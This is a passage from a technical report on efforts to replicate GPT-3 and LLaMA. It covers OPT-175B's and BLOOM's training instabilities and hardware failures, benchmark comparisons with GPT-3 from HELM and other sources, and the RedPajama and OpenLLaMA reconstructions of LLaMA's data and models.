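| Chips | 992 Nvidia A100s, rented from a cloud company | 384 Nvidia A100s, with 32 spares, on Jean Zay, a French state supercomputer |
| Main run | 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022 | 11 March to 5 July 2022 |
| Training text | 300 billion tokens, mostly English | 350 billion tokens in 59 languages |
| Computing budget | 1,024 chips for three months | Worth $2–5 million, including trials and smaller models |
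| Number format | float16 | bfloat16 |

### OPT-175B: false starts and a diverging loss

*Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a chapter of course notes based on the logbook, describes a team in a hurry. According to the logbook, letting the machines idle cost $2,500 an hour, which comes to about $5.5 million over three months. The engineers had no time for a broad search, so they tested a few settings and otherwise stayed close to what other groups had published. Trial runs on a smaller model exposed serious problems in their dataset. A bug in the code that splits each layer across several chips also wasted some early runs. The first full-size attempt, run 11, went badly enough that they dropped it and started again with run 12.

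Run 12 was unstable too. *OPT*, Meta's paper on the model, lists a peak learning rate of 1.2 × 10^-4, twice the rate OpenAI had published for GPT-3, and a smaller batch size than GPT-3's. The loss diverged several times, meaning that it kept climbing. The engineers then restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. A lower rate limits the damage from a misleading batch but also slows learning. Because of these changes, the learning rate followed a jagged line instead of the smooth decline Meta had planned.

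Meta's engineers learned to recognise two warning signs. The first was a scaling factor that fell towards zero. The training program needs this factor because it uses float16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits and rounds very small numbers to zero. To keep small gradients (the adjustments that training calculates for the weights) from vanishing, the program multiplies the loss by the factor and divides it out again later. If the gradients become too large for the format, the program skips the step and reduces the factor. A factor falling towards zero therefore means that the gradients are too large however much the program shrinks them. The second sign was a jump in the size of the last layer's outputs. The engineers chose restart points where the factor was still at least 1 and after which these outputs would shrink.

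The OPT-175B team also changed other settings during the run. Early on, they lowered the limit on overall gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3, which made training more stable. They replaced the AdamW optimizer with a simpler one, but progress stalled and they switched back. Resetting the loss-scaling factor by hand helped the run recover from some divergences but not others. A newer version of Nvidia's Megatron code kept the last layer's outputs smaller and ran faster.

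A group that reads only the settings table in a paper would miss most of this. Meta's paper summarizes the changes in about a page, but the details are in the logbook.

### Hardware failures and lost time

Faulty machines caused at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the bad ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 machines in all, and from the difference between the replacements and the manual restarts they estimated that the software had also restarted the run automatically at least 70 times. If each machine held the usual eight chips, the run used 124 machines at a time, so there were nearly as many replacements as machines. According to one entry, quoted in an online discussion of the logbook, the cloud company also "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster" while adding spares.

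A rough calculation shows how much of the time was productive. Meta put the arithmetic for the run at 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than the 6ND rule gives and so probably includes some recalculation. The chips reached up to 147 trillion FLOP per second each. Then

days needed at full speed = 4.3 × 10^23 ÷ (992 × 1.47 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 34.

The run took 63 calendar days, and about 54 percent of that time was productive. Another count gives 56 days, perhaps because it leaves out run 11, and raises the productive share to 61 percent. Over the 78 days Cottier estimated for the whole project, the share is 44 percent.

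The other 29 of the 63 days include time lost to idle machines, to steps the team discarded when it went back to a checkpoint, and to chips running below their best speed. At the logbook's price, those 29 days cost about $1.7 million. A group that budgeted for OPT-175B from the model's size and Meta's reported speed would have run out of money a little over halfway through.

### The failed trials before BLOOM

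BigScience had its failures before the main run. Its *tr8-104B-logs* (2021) show that it was running trials of a model with 104 billion parameters by September 2021. The trials went on for months, and *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, by Hugging Face, which led the engineering, calls them a complete failure. The loss kept diverging, so the team halved the learning rate, lengthened the initial warm-up, skipped the stretches of text where the trouble had begun, and changed the random seed, which usually just moved the problem elsewhere.

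One cause was a default setting in Nvidia's Megatron code, which spread the random starting weights around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02 unless told otherwise. According to *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024), the model could not get past its first few thousand steps until the team realized that this value was far too large. Stas Bekman, one of BLOOM's engineers, wrote the original version of this training manual.

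The reason is simple statistics. Each output of a layer is a sum of many products, one for every input. If the layer has H inputs of typical size 1 and the weights have a standard deviation of σ, the output has a typical size of

σ × √H.

GPT-2 is 1,600 numbers wide, so initial weights with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.02 give outputs of about 0.8. BLOOM is 14,336 numbers wide, and the same σ would give outputs of about 2.4. The BLOOM team adopted a formula from Microsoft and Nvidia's paper on their 530-billion-parameter model, σ = √(1 ÷ 3H), where H is the model's width. The formula gives a σ of 0.00482 for BLOOM and keeps outputs at about 0.58 for a model of any width.

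The fix had therefore already been published, and the team also consulted an older paper with a similar formula. They had not known which of dozens of settings to change. Meta avoided the problem by copying a value of 0.006 from an example script for a 175-billion-parameter model in the same Megatron code.

The team found another fix by accident while testing bitsandbytes, a memory-saving library. The engineers noticed that it normalized the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model. They added a similar step, which rescales each list to a standard size before the first layer, and training became much more stable. Nobody could fully explain why at the time. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) later examined checkpoints of one of its own models and suggested that training may become unstable when embeddings shrink. Normalization would prevent that shrinkage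 from reaching the next layer, but this explanation is a hypothesis based on a different model.

A third change reordered two operations. Attention multiplies two large tables of numbers and then divides the result by a constant, but dividing doesn't help if the product is already too big for float16. An engineer called Corby Rosset proposed dividing each table by the square root of the constant before multiplying, which gives the same answer and avoids the large intermediate product.

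### Bfloat16

Float16 can't hold a number above 65,504, so even 256 × 256 is too large. Bfloat16 also uses 16 bits but gives more of them to range and fewer to precision. It can hold numbers up to about 3 × 10^38, but it rounds more coarsely. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008.

Training tolerates this imprecision because each step is only a rough correction, and later steps make up for earlier errors. Some sums need more precision, so the program keeps a full copy of the weights in a 32-bit format and applies the corrections to that copy. It also has to add up gradients from different parts of a batch in 32 bits.

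BigScience could switch to bfloat16 because it was about to move to A100 chips, which support the format. Nvidia's and Microsoft's engineers had also advised it to switch, after training their 530-billion-parameter model. In January 2022 Olatunji Ruwase, of Microsoft's DeepSpeed team, wrote an optimizer for bfloat16, and BigScience had to debug it in the last weeks before the run. Meta's paper, which described similar trouble with float16, confirmed the decision but came out in May, when BLOOM was already half trained.

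BigScience also trained BLOOM on much cleaner text. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, another chapter of the manual by Bekman and Foreman (2024), identifies float16 and garbage in the data as probably the two main obstacles for the 104-billion-parameter model. It lists embedding normalization among the changes that made the difference, and the other chapter describes the smaller initialization as crucial too. The team made all these changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed, or whether BLOOM still needed the normalization once it used bfloat16. Copying all the changes is safe, but some may no longer matter.

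### BLOOM's main run

Hugging Face describes the two months before the run as the hardest part. The team got its A100s at the last moment and found faults that appeared only when it used all 48 machines. For example, the program froze until the engineers split the optimizer's work into smaller groups and turned on a debugging option that makes the chips finish each operation before starting another.

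After that, the loss spiked only once and recovered within 200 steps. One or two chips failed in a typical week. The team saved a checkpoint every three hours, so a crash lost an hour and a half of training on average, and spare machines took over while the supercomputer's staff replaced the faulty parts. Several times a software deadlock or a full disk stopped the run for 5 to 10 hours. Over 116 days, chip failures would have meant losing about 25 to 50 hours. Even with five stoppages of 10 hours each, the total lost time would be less than 4 percent of the run.

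One person could usually watch the run alone. Team members in Europe and western Canada covered most of the day. The cluster's scheduling software allowed only the person who had started a job to stop it, so the team built a switch that let colleagues stop it while that person slept.

A group at Tsinghua University trained GLM-130B on 768 A100s in about two months of the same year. Foreman, Nichols and colleagues (2026) report in *Production Pre-Training at Scale*, a talk from Argonne National Laboratory, that spikes became increasingly frequent during training, and that the model recovered from some while others ended in NaN (not-a-number) values. This was closer to Meta's experience with OPT-175B than to BLOOM's smoother training. All three teams had plenty of A100s and the GPT-3 paper, but they had quite different amounts of trouble within a single year.

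### Failure rates and automatic recovery

A training run usually stops when any one of its chips fails, so runs on more chips stop more often. If a chip fails on average once in h hours, a run on n chips will fail about every h ÷ n hours. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses 50,000 hours as an example value of h for Nvidia's H100. At that rate, a run on 1,000 chips fails about every two days, and a run on 16,384 chips fails about every three hours.

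Meta's training run for the largest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, had 419 failures in a 54-day period on 16,384 H100 GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware, the GPUs or their memory caused about half of the failures.

| Run | Failures counted | Chip-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | About 105 restarts for hardware, partly estimated | About 14,000 |
| BLOOM | One or two chips a week, out of about 400 | 34,000 to 67,000 |
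| Llama 3 405B | 419 failures | About 51,000 |

The teams counted different things, but the gap between OPT-175B and the others is probably too large for that to explain. Meta's rented cluster seems to have been unusually unreliable. With machines as reliable as those it used for Llama 3, Meta would have had a failure about every two days instead of about every 14 hours. Some of the trouble recorded in the logbook was therefore bad luck with a supplier, which another group might not have.

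Meta had also changed how it handled failures. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a course at Argonne, Foreman (2026) reports that software recovered from 99 percent of the Llama 3 failures automatically. If each failure had stopped training for an hour and a half, as with BLOOM, Meta would have lost almost half of the 54 days. The run was productive more than 90 percent of the time, so the average failure took up less than 20 minutes.

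Argonne's system automates what Meta's engineers did by hand in 2021. It reserves 522 machines for a job that needs 512. If a machine breaks, the program finds its name in the error messages, swaps in a spare and restarts the job from the last checkpoint. Some failures produce no error message because every chip is waiting for another, so the program also checks whether the job has stopped reporting progress. On a Friday evening in May 2026, a job stopped reporting after its 37th step. Thirty minutes later, the program killed the job, replaced one machine that might have been at fault and started again without anyone having to come in.

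### What a log can pass on

The entries differ in how much use they are to a stranger.

| Problem | What a reader can copy | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss diverges | Go back to a checkpoint where the scaling factor is at least 1, and lower the learning rate | A sense of when to step in and how far to lower it |
| First steps fail | The formula for initial weights | A reason to suspect this setting |
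| Float16 overflows | Use bfloat16, with 32-bit copies and sums | Working software for the format |
| Program freezes on 48 machines | A debugging option and smaller optimizer groups | Access to 48 machines, to find the next such fault |
| Chips fail | Regular checkpoints, spares, automatic restarts | Staff who repair the machines |

Settings and formulas are the easiest to pass on, and once someone builds them into standard software, newcomers can use them without reading about them. Warning signs are nearly as easy to pass on if they include a number. Other settings apply to only one machine. Foreman and colleagues found that spare machines and regular tests of the model's ability are useful everywhere, but settings for communication between chips must be worked out again for each type of hardware and each software version.

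How to judge when to intervene is harder to write down. A 13-billion-parameter model that BigScience trained first had many spikes, some huge, and recovered quickly from all of them. The 104-billion-parameter model once took about 2,000 steps to recover, and another time began to recover but then diverged for good. These cases look much the same in the first few minutes. Waiting may waste days, but intervening every time loses progress that the model would have recovered on its own. Bekman and Foreman write that people develop an intuition for loss curves by studying many of them, and admit that most of their own explanations are educated guesses. Inspecting the text just before a spike seldom helps because the trouble often starts many steps earlier.

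Reading a log doesn't give a group access to people either. Hugging Face paid more than half a dozen full-time employees to work on BLOOM. Microsoft's developers worked on the project's needs for many weeks, Nvidia's answered numerous questions, and the developers of PyTorch, the underlying software, fixed bugs for it. Like Collins's laser builders, BigScience succeeded while in regular contact with people who had already done the work. But much of what it got from them was software, which the next group could download.

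### Whether later teams used the logs

Readers praised Meta's logbook as soon as it appeared. A user named nharada on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, called it "the true secret sauce", though another reader, asked for highlights, said there were none. Meta AI hoped the logbook would help newcomers, but neither that hope nor the praise is evidence that it helped anyone train a model better.

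Training manuals and courses are better evidence. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a page of Bekman's manual, calls such logs one of the best sources on instability and choosing settings, and links to those of OPT-175B, BLOOM, GLM-130B and two later models. The course notes on infrastructure turn Meta's mistakes into a procedure of testing the parallel code before a long run, practising recovery from a crash, and writing down why each setting changed. Students who follow it will avoid some of Meta's problems without having to read the 114-page logbook.

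The Argonne talk and course, from June and August 2026, both cite Meta's logbook four years after its release, mainly to show that failures are normal. The citation appears in a table with one line for each model. That table also lists "frequent loss spikes" for BLOOM, which contradicts Bekman's account of a single spike, even though Foreman maintains the version of the manual that contains this account. Bekman worked on the run, so the manual is the better source. A citation like this shows little more than that people know the logs exist.

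No team has reported saving time by using a setting or decision from one of these logs. The clearest case of lessons carrying over is BLOOM, whose developers applied what they had learned from their own failed trials.

Later runs also show that knowing the standard remedies for loss spikes isn't always enough to stop them. Marin's developers, who were training an open 32-billion-parameter model, noticed that unusually large weight updates came before each spike, as earlier research had found. According to their log, *Marin 32B Spike Fixing*, they tightened the limit on gradients, skipped abnormal steps and capped the updates, with little effect. After a later spike, the loss did not return to its earlier level.

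At Argonne, an 80-billion-parameter model failed within 14 steps with three optimizers, even in bfloat16. The course lists a long warm-up and a limit on gradients as remedies, both of which Meta had used in 2021.

Foreman and colleagues also describe a mistake that Hugging Face's account of BLOOM could have prevented. They stored the main copy of their weights in bfloat16 instead of a 32-bit format. Some of the weights start at exactly 1, where bfloat16 can only represent values about 0.008 apart, and each correction was about 0.000016. Every correction was lost to rounding, so those weights stayed at 1 for more than 17,000 training steps. The loss curve still looked reasonable because the other weights were learning. The team noticed the mistake only because the model's score on a test of school science questions never rose above chance.

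## How closely OPT-175B and BLOOM matched GPT-3

Meta's OPT-175B came close to GPT-3's published scores on average but fell short on several tests, and the match was less clear when prompts included worked examples. BLOOM ranked lower than OPT-175B on English tests, though BigScience never meant it as an exact copy of GPT-3. Both shortfalls are hard to measure because scores depend heavily on the prompt and because, by 2022, people used the name GPT-3 for several models.

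### Meta's own comparison

Meta evaluated OPT-175B on 16 standard language tests, which include choosing the end of a story, answering school science questions and working out what a pronoun refers to. The team used OpenAI's prompts, tried to recreate the rest of OpenAI's test procedure, and compared the results mainly with the accuracies in the GPT-3 paper.

*OPT* reports that, with no worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tests and did worse on 3. It names only two of those three: ARC Challenge (hard science questions) and MultiRC (questions about a paragraph). On three more tests, scores for both OpenAI's and Meta's models changed erratically as the models got larger. Two of these tests have only 56 and 104 questions, so a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 7 points on the first and 5 on the second.

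Meta's overall average covers 14 tests. It leaves out MultiRC, which seemed to favour GPT-3, and WiC, a test of word meanings on which the OPT models always won. When Meta ran OpenAI's own model through its procedure for MultiRC, it could not reproduce GPT-3's published score. The two companies had therefore probably run the test differently, which may explain part of OPT's shortfall.

Meta's paper is inconsistent about how OPT compares with GPT-3 on prompts with one or a few worked examples. The text describes the two families as performing similarly on average, but the chart's caption states that OPT "lags behind GPT-3 models". The difference matters because the title of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper advertised the ability to learn from a few examples.

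Meta also compared OPT-175B with Davinci, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold through its API, on tests of harmful language. OPT-175B was much better at recognizing hate speech. When given a few examples and a yes-or-no question, it had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.759, compared with 0.354 for Davinci. It was also more likely than Davinci to write toxic text. Meta suspected that both differences came from the large amount of unmoderated Reddit discussion in OPT-175B's training data, and that OpenAI might have added safety controls to the API.

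### Stanford's independent tests

The best independent comparison comes from Stanford University's HELM project. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) ran 30 models, including OPT-175B, BLOOM and davinci (the original GPT-3), on the same tests, with the same prompts and usually five worked examples.

HELM ranks the models by how often they win. For each of 16 main tests, it compares every model with every other, and

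win rate = comparisons in which the model was more accurate ÷ all its comparisons.

Each of the 30 models was compared with the other 29 on up to 16 tests. GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM all finished in the top ten, with BLOOM near the bottom of that group. OPT-175B was the most accurate of the 10 open models. Text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, finished first and won more than 90 percent of its comparisons.

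A win rate counts a loss by a tenth of a point the same as a loss by ten points, so the ranking can disagree with individual scores, as it does for OPT-175B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, OPT-175B scored about 10 points below the best open model and more than 15 points below text-davinci-002, OpenAI's newer model. On a test of detecting toxic comments, it scored 50.1 percent, no better than guessing.

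Other results put OPT-175B level with the original GPT-3 (davinci) or ahead of it. OPT-175B got 29.4 percent on reasoning puzzles written in ordinary language, more than davinci and every other text model except text-davinci-002. Liang and colleagues list OPT-175B and davinci, but not BLOOM, among the models that came in the top three on at least one of nine question-answering tests.

OPT-175B and BLOOM were also among the five models that best predicted text, measured in bits per byte, on three collections of English. They therefore did better than davinci on the measure that pretraining directly improves. But one of the collections was the Pile, and Meta had used part of it for training. Liang and colleagues also found that a model's bits per byte on the Pile was a poor predictor of its accuracy on other tests.

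HELM's summary for general readers, *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022), can make the copies seem worse than they were. In it, Bommasani, Liang and Lee write that OPT-175B, BLOOM and GLM-130B underperform models that are not open. But their examples of the stronger models are a model from Anthropic, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, and text-davinci-002, none of which is the GPT-3 that Meta set out to copy.

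### Changing models, prompts and leaked questions

OpenAI kept improving the models it sold under the GPT-3 name. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Epoch AI's *GPT-3 175B (davinci)* gives the original model 9 percent, while HELM gives the later text-davinci-002 35 percent. Someone who compared OPT-175B with OpenAI's latest model in late 2022 would have noticed a large difference even if Meta had copied the 2020 model perfectly.

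Instruction tuning may not explain the whole difference, though. *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (2023), a blog post by a researcher who reviewed the papers on these models, points out that instruction-tuned versions of OPT and BLOOM were still much worse than OpenAI's. The underlying models may have been weaker, or OpenAI may have been better at tuning. Bommasani and colleagues note that OpenAI's tuning method was not public.

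Prompts are an even larger source of uncertainty. The next table shows OPT-175B's accuracy on two multiple-choice tests under three procedures.

| Procedure | HellaSwag | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Score each answer separately by its probability | 79.1 | 44.6 |
| The same, adjusted for how likely the answer is on its own | 54.8 | 58.6 |
| Show all the answers together, as in an exam | 30.2 | 30.9 |

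No single testing procedure is fair to every model. When the prompt listed all the answer choices together, Anthropic's model scored 69.6 percent on OpenBookQA, almost 40 points more than OPT-175B. With an adjusted procedure, OPT-175B scored about 3 points more than Anthropic's model.

Scores for the original GPT-3 vary too, though less widely. Epoch AI lists 78 percent for davinci on HellaSwag, but EleutherAI had measured 59.2 percent when it compared the model with GPT-NeoX-20B. The choice of worked examples can also matter. On one reading comprehension test, davinci scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with three different sets of examples. BLOOM's accuracy on the same test fell from about 60 percent to 8.5 percent with a prompt that suited Anthropic's model. Mai and Liang (2024) complain in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that the MMLU scores developers report are often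 not comparable because developers choose their own procedures.

A model may also have seen the test questions during training. OpenAI knew it had accidentally included some in GPT-3's training data, and Liang and colleagues say they have little idea how far this affects the 30 models they tested. After OPT-175B performed surprisingly well on a public test of conversation, Meta ran it on a hidden version that the organizers had never released, and the score was the same. Leaked questions are therefore an unlikely explanation for that result, but few tests have a hidden version.

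### BLOOM and GLM-130B

BigScience wanted a multilingual model that performed comparably to other recent systems. *BLOOM* (2024), its paper on the model, reports "competitive" performance on a wide variety of benchmarks and better results after further training on many tasks. BLOOM was designed to emulate GPT-3 and has almost exactly as many parameters, but it represents word order differently and has the extra normalization step that BigScience added during its failed trials.

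Only about 30 percent of BLOOM's training text, measured in bytes, was English. Another 11 percent was computer code, and the rest was in 45 other languages. If the tokens divided the same way, BLOOM was trained on about 110 billion tokens of English. That is a little over a third of the total number of tokens used to train GPT-3, most of which were English.

The scaling formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose that the other languages and the code taught BLOOM nothing about English. Then its loss on English would be higher than GPT-3's by

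2085.4 ÷ (110 billion)^0.366 − 2085.4 ÷ (300 billion)^0.366 ≈ 0.06.

Shrinking GPT-3 from 175 billion parameters to about 24 billion would raise its loss by the same amount. This estimate is a worst case, and HELM's results suggest that the actual increase was smaller, since BLOOM ranked above GPT-NeoX-20B, which had trained on far more English. Any shortfall on English tests is weak evidence about BigScience's skill, because the team used most of its computation to make BLOOM multilingual, which GPT-3's developers had not attempted.

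GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University, was also compared with GPT-3. Its developers reported that it matched or outperformed GPT-3 on some tasks. According to the 2023 blog post, this probably would not hold over the wider range of tests in the GPT-3 paper. In HELM, GLM-130B ranked in the top ten. It was less accurate overall than OPT-175B but handled typing errors and similar disturbances better. It did best on four tests when the prompt introduced it as an expert AI assistant, which the standard prompts did not do.

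### Possible causes of the shortfall

The blog post is the fullest attempt to explain why the public models fell short, which it attributes to both the training data and the training process. It judges success by the performance reported in the GPT-3 paper, which it says OPT-175B and BLOOM failed to match and Google's PaLM exceeded.

OpenAI trained a classifier to select good web pages for its training data, but according to the post, Meta and BigScience did not. The public datasets were also smaller than OpenAI's.

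| Model | Tokens in the dataset | Tokens processed in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 500 billion | 300 billion |
| OPT-175B | 180 billion | 300 billion |
| BLOOM | 341 billion | 366 billion |

OPT-175B was therefore trained on its dataset about 1.7 times over on average, whereas much of GPT-3's dataset went unused in training. According to the post, OPT-175B's data also still contained many duplicates. That may be a misreading of Meta's remark that the Pile was full of duplicates, which seems to describe the dataset before Meta cleaned it.

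To keep training stable, Meta also dropped parts of the Pile that had caused sudden jumps in the gradients in tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, along with other parts it considered unsuitable. It kept web pages, patents, film subtitles and mathematics exercises but left out biomedical papers, court opinions and computer code. Training on less specialist text would plausibly lower a model's scores on ARC Challenge and MMLU, but nobody has tested this by retraining OPT-175B on the full Pile.

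The post also points to the training process, citing OPT-175B's unstable run and Meta's repeated changes to its settings. *OPT* confirms that changing the learning rate clearly affected the model's loss during training. Meta could not afford to repeat the run without the changes, so it doesn't know whether they left the final model worse. The post lists float16, the number format that caused Meta and BigScience so much trouble, as another possible cause. But OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 chips, where float16 was the only 16-bit option, so the format can't by itself explain why a copy was worse than GPT-3. For BLOOM, the post names the extra normalization step as a cause. BigScience had found that this step hurt performance on tasks without worked examples.

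PaLM's success only weakly supports any of these explanations. It had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and was trained on more than twice as many tokens, so it would probably have scored higher even with some of the OPT-175B faults described in the post.

HELM's results make the training data a more likely cause of OPT-175B's weaknesses than the unstable training. If Meta's interventions during training had seriously damaged the model, it should have been worse at predicting ordinary text, but it was among the best. Its weaknesses were on particular kinds of test, as one would expect from a model trained on different text. The Reddit discussions in Meta's data weaken this argument, because they probably helped OPT-175B predict the tweets that make up one of HELM's text collections.

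### Cottier's revised judgement

Cottier originally classed OPT-175B as a successful replication because its average accuracy on 14 tests was about 2 percent below GPT-3's. When he published the study, one reader commented that people who had used OPT-175B often complained that it was much worse than GPT-3, or even than GPT-NeoX-20B. The reader suspected that it did well on benchmarks but was less useful in practice. Another reader had the same impression from conversations, blogs and social media.

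The first reader also noted, as a possible objection to this evidence, that the GPT-3 of 2022 was very different from the GPT-3 of 2020. Cottier didn't think this mattered much, because Meta's main tests used the figures from OpenAI's 2020 paper. He replied that if he were starting again, he probably would not class OPT-175B as a successful replication. He said he had held the study back for some months and had missed new evidence while revising it. In January 2023, he added a note extending this judgement to BLOOM.

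Cottier's answer to the objection is incomplete. It shows that Meta compared OPT-175B with the right GPT-3, but the users who complained may have compared it with text-davinci-002. HELM also contradicts the claim that OPT-175B was worse than GPT-NeoX-20B, at least on accuracy, since every model in its top ten had more than 50 billion parameters. Cottier may still be right about the original GPT-3, but user complaints are poor evidence for that.

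The result of the 2 percent test depends on which score is used. StereoSet, in the table below, measures how consistently a model assigns higher probability to sensible sentences than to nonsense, and the extent of its bias toward stereotypes.

| Comparison | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | Difference | Within 2 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 tests (Cottier) | – | – | About −2 percent | Just |
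| HellaSwag (Epoch AI; HELM) | 78 | 79.1 | +1.4 percent | Yes |
| StereoSet, combined score | 60.8 | 60.0 | −1.3 percent | Yes |
| StereoSet, sensible sentences only | 77.6 | 74.8 | −3.6 percent | No |
| Recognizing hate speech, no examples (F1) | 0.628 | 0.667 | +6.2 percent | No, but better |

OPT-175B qualifies as a replication of GPT-3 on the average score that Cottier used, but not on some individual tests. The strictest reading of his definition requires an identical architecture, which rules out OPT-175B regardless of its scores, because Meta used a simpler activation function (the operation that determines how strongly each unit responds) than OpenAI had. BLOOM and GLM-130B differ more from GPT-3's design and were never candidates.

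The threshold is also too small to measure reliably on most single tests. HELM used at most 1,000 questions for tests such as TruthfulQA. With that many questions, a score of 60 percent has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is more than the 1.2 points the threshold allows.

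## LLaMA: rebuilding the training data and the model

In February 2023, nine months after publishing OPT-175B, Meta published *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), which described four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with a thirteenth of the parameters and, by the 6ND rule, a quarter of the training computation. The scaling formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted predicts a slightly higher loss for LLaMA-13B (2.05) than for GPT-3 (2.01), so better training text or a better model design probably made up the difference. Within four months, two researchers at Berkeley had replicated the two smaller LLaMA models, sooner than anyone had replicated GPT-2 or GPT-3.

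### What Meta published and what it kept

Touvron and colleagues published most of the settings that Leahy had to guess for GPT-2. They gave each model's width, number of layers, learning rate and batch size, along with the optimizer settings and the learning rate schedule. They modified the standard transformer in ways that other groups had already described, such as using PaLM's activation function and a way of representing word order that they credited to GPT-Neo.

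Meta also trained small models on far more tokens than is compute-optimal under DeepMind's scaling law, because a small model takes less compute to run after training. LLaMA-7B was trained on a trillion tokens, or about 150 per parameter, and was still improving when training ended. For the largest model, 2,048 A100 chips each processed about 380 tokens a second, so training on 1.4 trillion tokens took 21 days. By the 6ND rule, the chips ran at about 48 percent utilization.

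All the training text came from seven public sources. The paper lists them, gives each one's share of the training mix, and briefly describes the filtering. But Meta did not release the finished dataset or the training code. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week after the announcement someone posted them publicly online. The licence still barred commercial use, so groups that wanted to build products had a reason to train their own version.

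### RedPajama's copy of the data

Together AI, a cloud computing company, worked with several universities to rebuild the dataset and released the result, RedPajama-V1, in April 2023. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, later listed the choices they had to make. The table compares the two datasets by size. Meta didn't publish token counts for each source, but they follow from its other figures:

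tokens in a source = its share of the training mix × 1.4 trillion ÷ passes through it.

For code from GitHub, this gives 0.045 × 1.4 trillion ÷ 0.64, or about 98 billion.

| Source | LLaMA, billion tokens | RedPajama, billion tokens | What RedPajama's team had to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 853 | 878 | Which snapshots, what classifier and how strict a threshold |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 198 | 175 | Nothing, as the dataset is public |
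| GitHub | 98 | 59 | Rules for low-quality files |
| arXiv papers | 33 | 28 | Little |
| Books | 28 | 26 | How to find near-duplicates |
| Stack Exchange | 27 | 20 | Little |
| Wikipedia | 26 | 24 | Which version |
| Total | About 1,260 | About 1,210 | |

The hardest choice was how to filter Common Crawl, which supplied two thirds of LLaMA's training mix. Meta had trained a classifier to distinguish pages cited by Wikipedia from random pages, and kept only those that resembled the cited pages. It did not explain how it built the classifier or where it set the threshold. Weber and colleagues collected 300,000 pages that Wikipedia cites, trained their own classifier and dropped every page that scored below 0.25. They chose that threshold because it left about as much text as Meta had, though not necessarily the same pages.

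For GitHub, they deleted files with very long lines, too few letters and digits, or unfamiliar file types, and ended up with 40 percent less code than Meta had.

Some of the differences were avoidable. Meta's web pages came from 2017 to 2020, but RedPajama's came from 2019 to 2023. Weber and colleagues used a March 2023 version of Wikipedia and list LLaMA's version as an uncertainty, although Meta's paper gives its date as June to August 2022. They later withdrew Books3, which LLaMA also used, because of copyright problems, so RedPajama is now a less faithful copy than it was at first.

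### RedPajama's own models

To test the quality of the data, Weber and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, called RedPajama-INCITE, on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Summit had plenty of chips, but they were older V100s, so the team had to use float16, the format that had caused problems for OPT-175B and BLOOM. To keep training stable, they lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's learning rate to 1.2 × 10^-4, less than half of Meta's 3 × 10^-4. They also had to recompile PyTorch for the machine's unusual processors.

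The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1 on Stanford's HELM tests, compared with 47.2 for LLaMA-7B. It did about as well as LLaMA on tests that require writing an answer, but worse on tests that compare the probabilities the model assigns to given answers.

On eight other tests, LLaMA's average is probably nearly two points higher than RedPajama's, although the comparison shows them tied at 68.8. The comparison gives LLaMA 52.5 on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions. In a separate evaluation, LLaMA-7B got 68 on ARC Easy by plain accuracy and 52 after an adjustment for the length of the answers, so the comparison seems to have used the adjusted score for LLaMA and the plain one for RedPajama. With 68, LLaMA's average rises to about 70.7.

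Weber and colleagues blamed both float16 and the gaps in Meta's description of its data. They could not separate the two causes from their run alone, but a second project used the same data on better hardware.

### OpenLLaMA

Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, the two Berkeley researchers, set up their project in late April 2023. According to the project's page, openlm-research's *OpenLLaMA* (2023), they copied LLaMA's architecture and training settings exactly and changed only the data, using RedPajama instead. They trained on Google's TPUs, some of them donated, with software they had written.

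Most of Geng and Liu's recorded trouble came from the tokenizer. The first version deleted line breaks. After users noticed, Geng and Liu fixed it and had restarted training by 15 May. The next version still merged several spaces into one, which breaks code in languages such as Python, where indentation is part of the syntax. They released the finished 3- and 7-billion-parameter models on 7 June and the 13-billion-parameter model on 15 June, all with this flaw. In July they released second versions of the two smaller models with a new tokenizer and a different data mix.

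Geng and Liu could test LLaMA themselves because they had its weights, which nobody copying GPT-3 had. Published scores would have been less reliable for comparison. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports that LLaMA's MMLU scores on a public leaderboard were well below those in Meta's paper. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the average covers all 21 scores that Geng and Liu reported.

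| Test | LLaMA-7B | OpenLLaMA 7B | LLaMA-13B | OpenLLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 56 | 53 | 59 | 56 |
| ARC Challenge | 39 | 37 | 44 | 41 |
| ARC Easy | 68 | 72 | 75 | 75 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 75 | 71 | 71 | 75 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 78 | 76 | 79 | 77 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 68 | 67 | 70 | 70 |
| Average | 55 | 55 | 57 | 57 |

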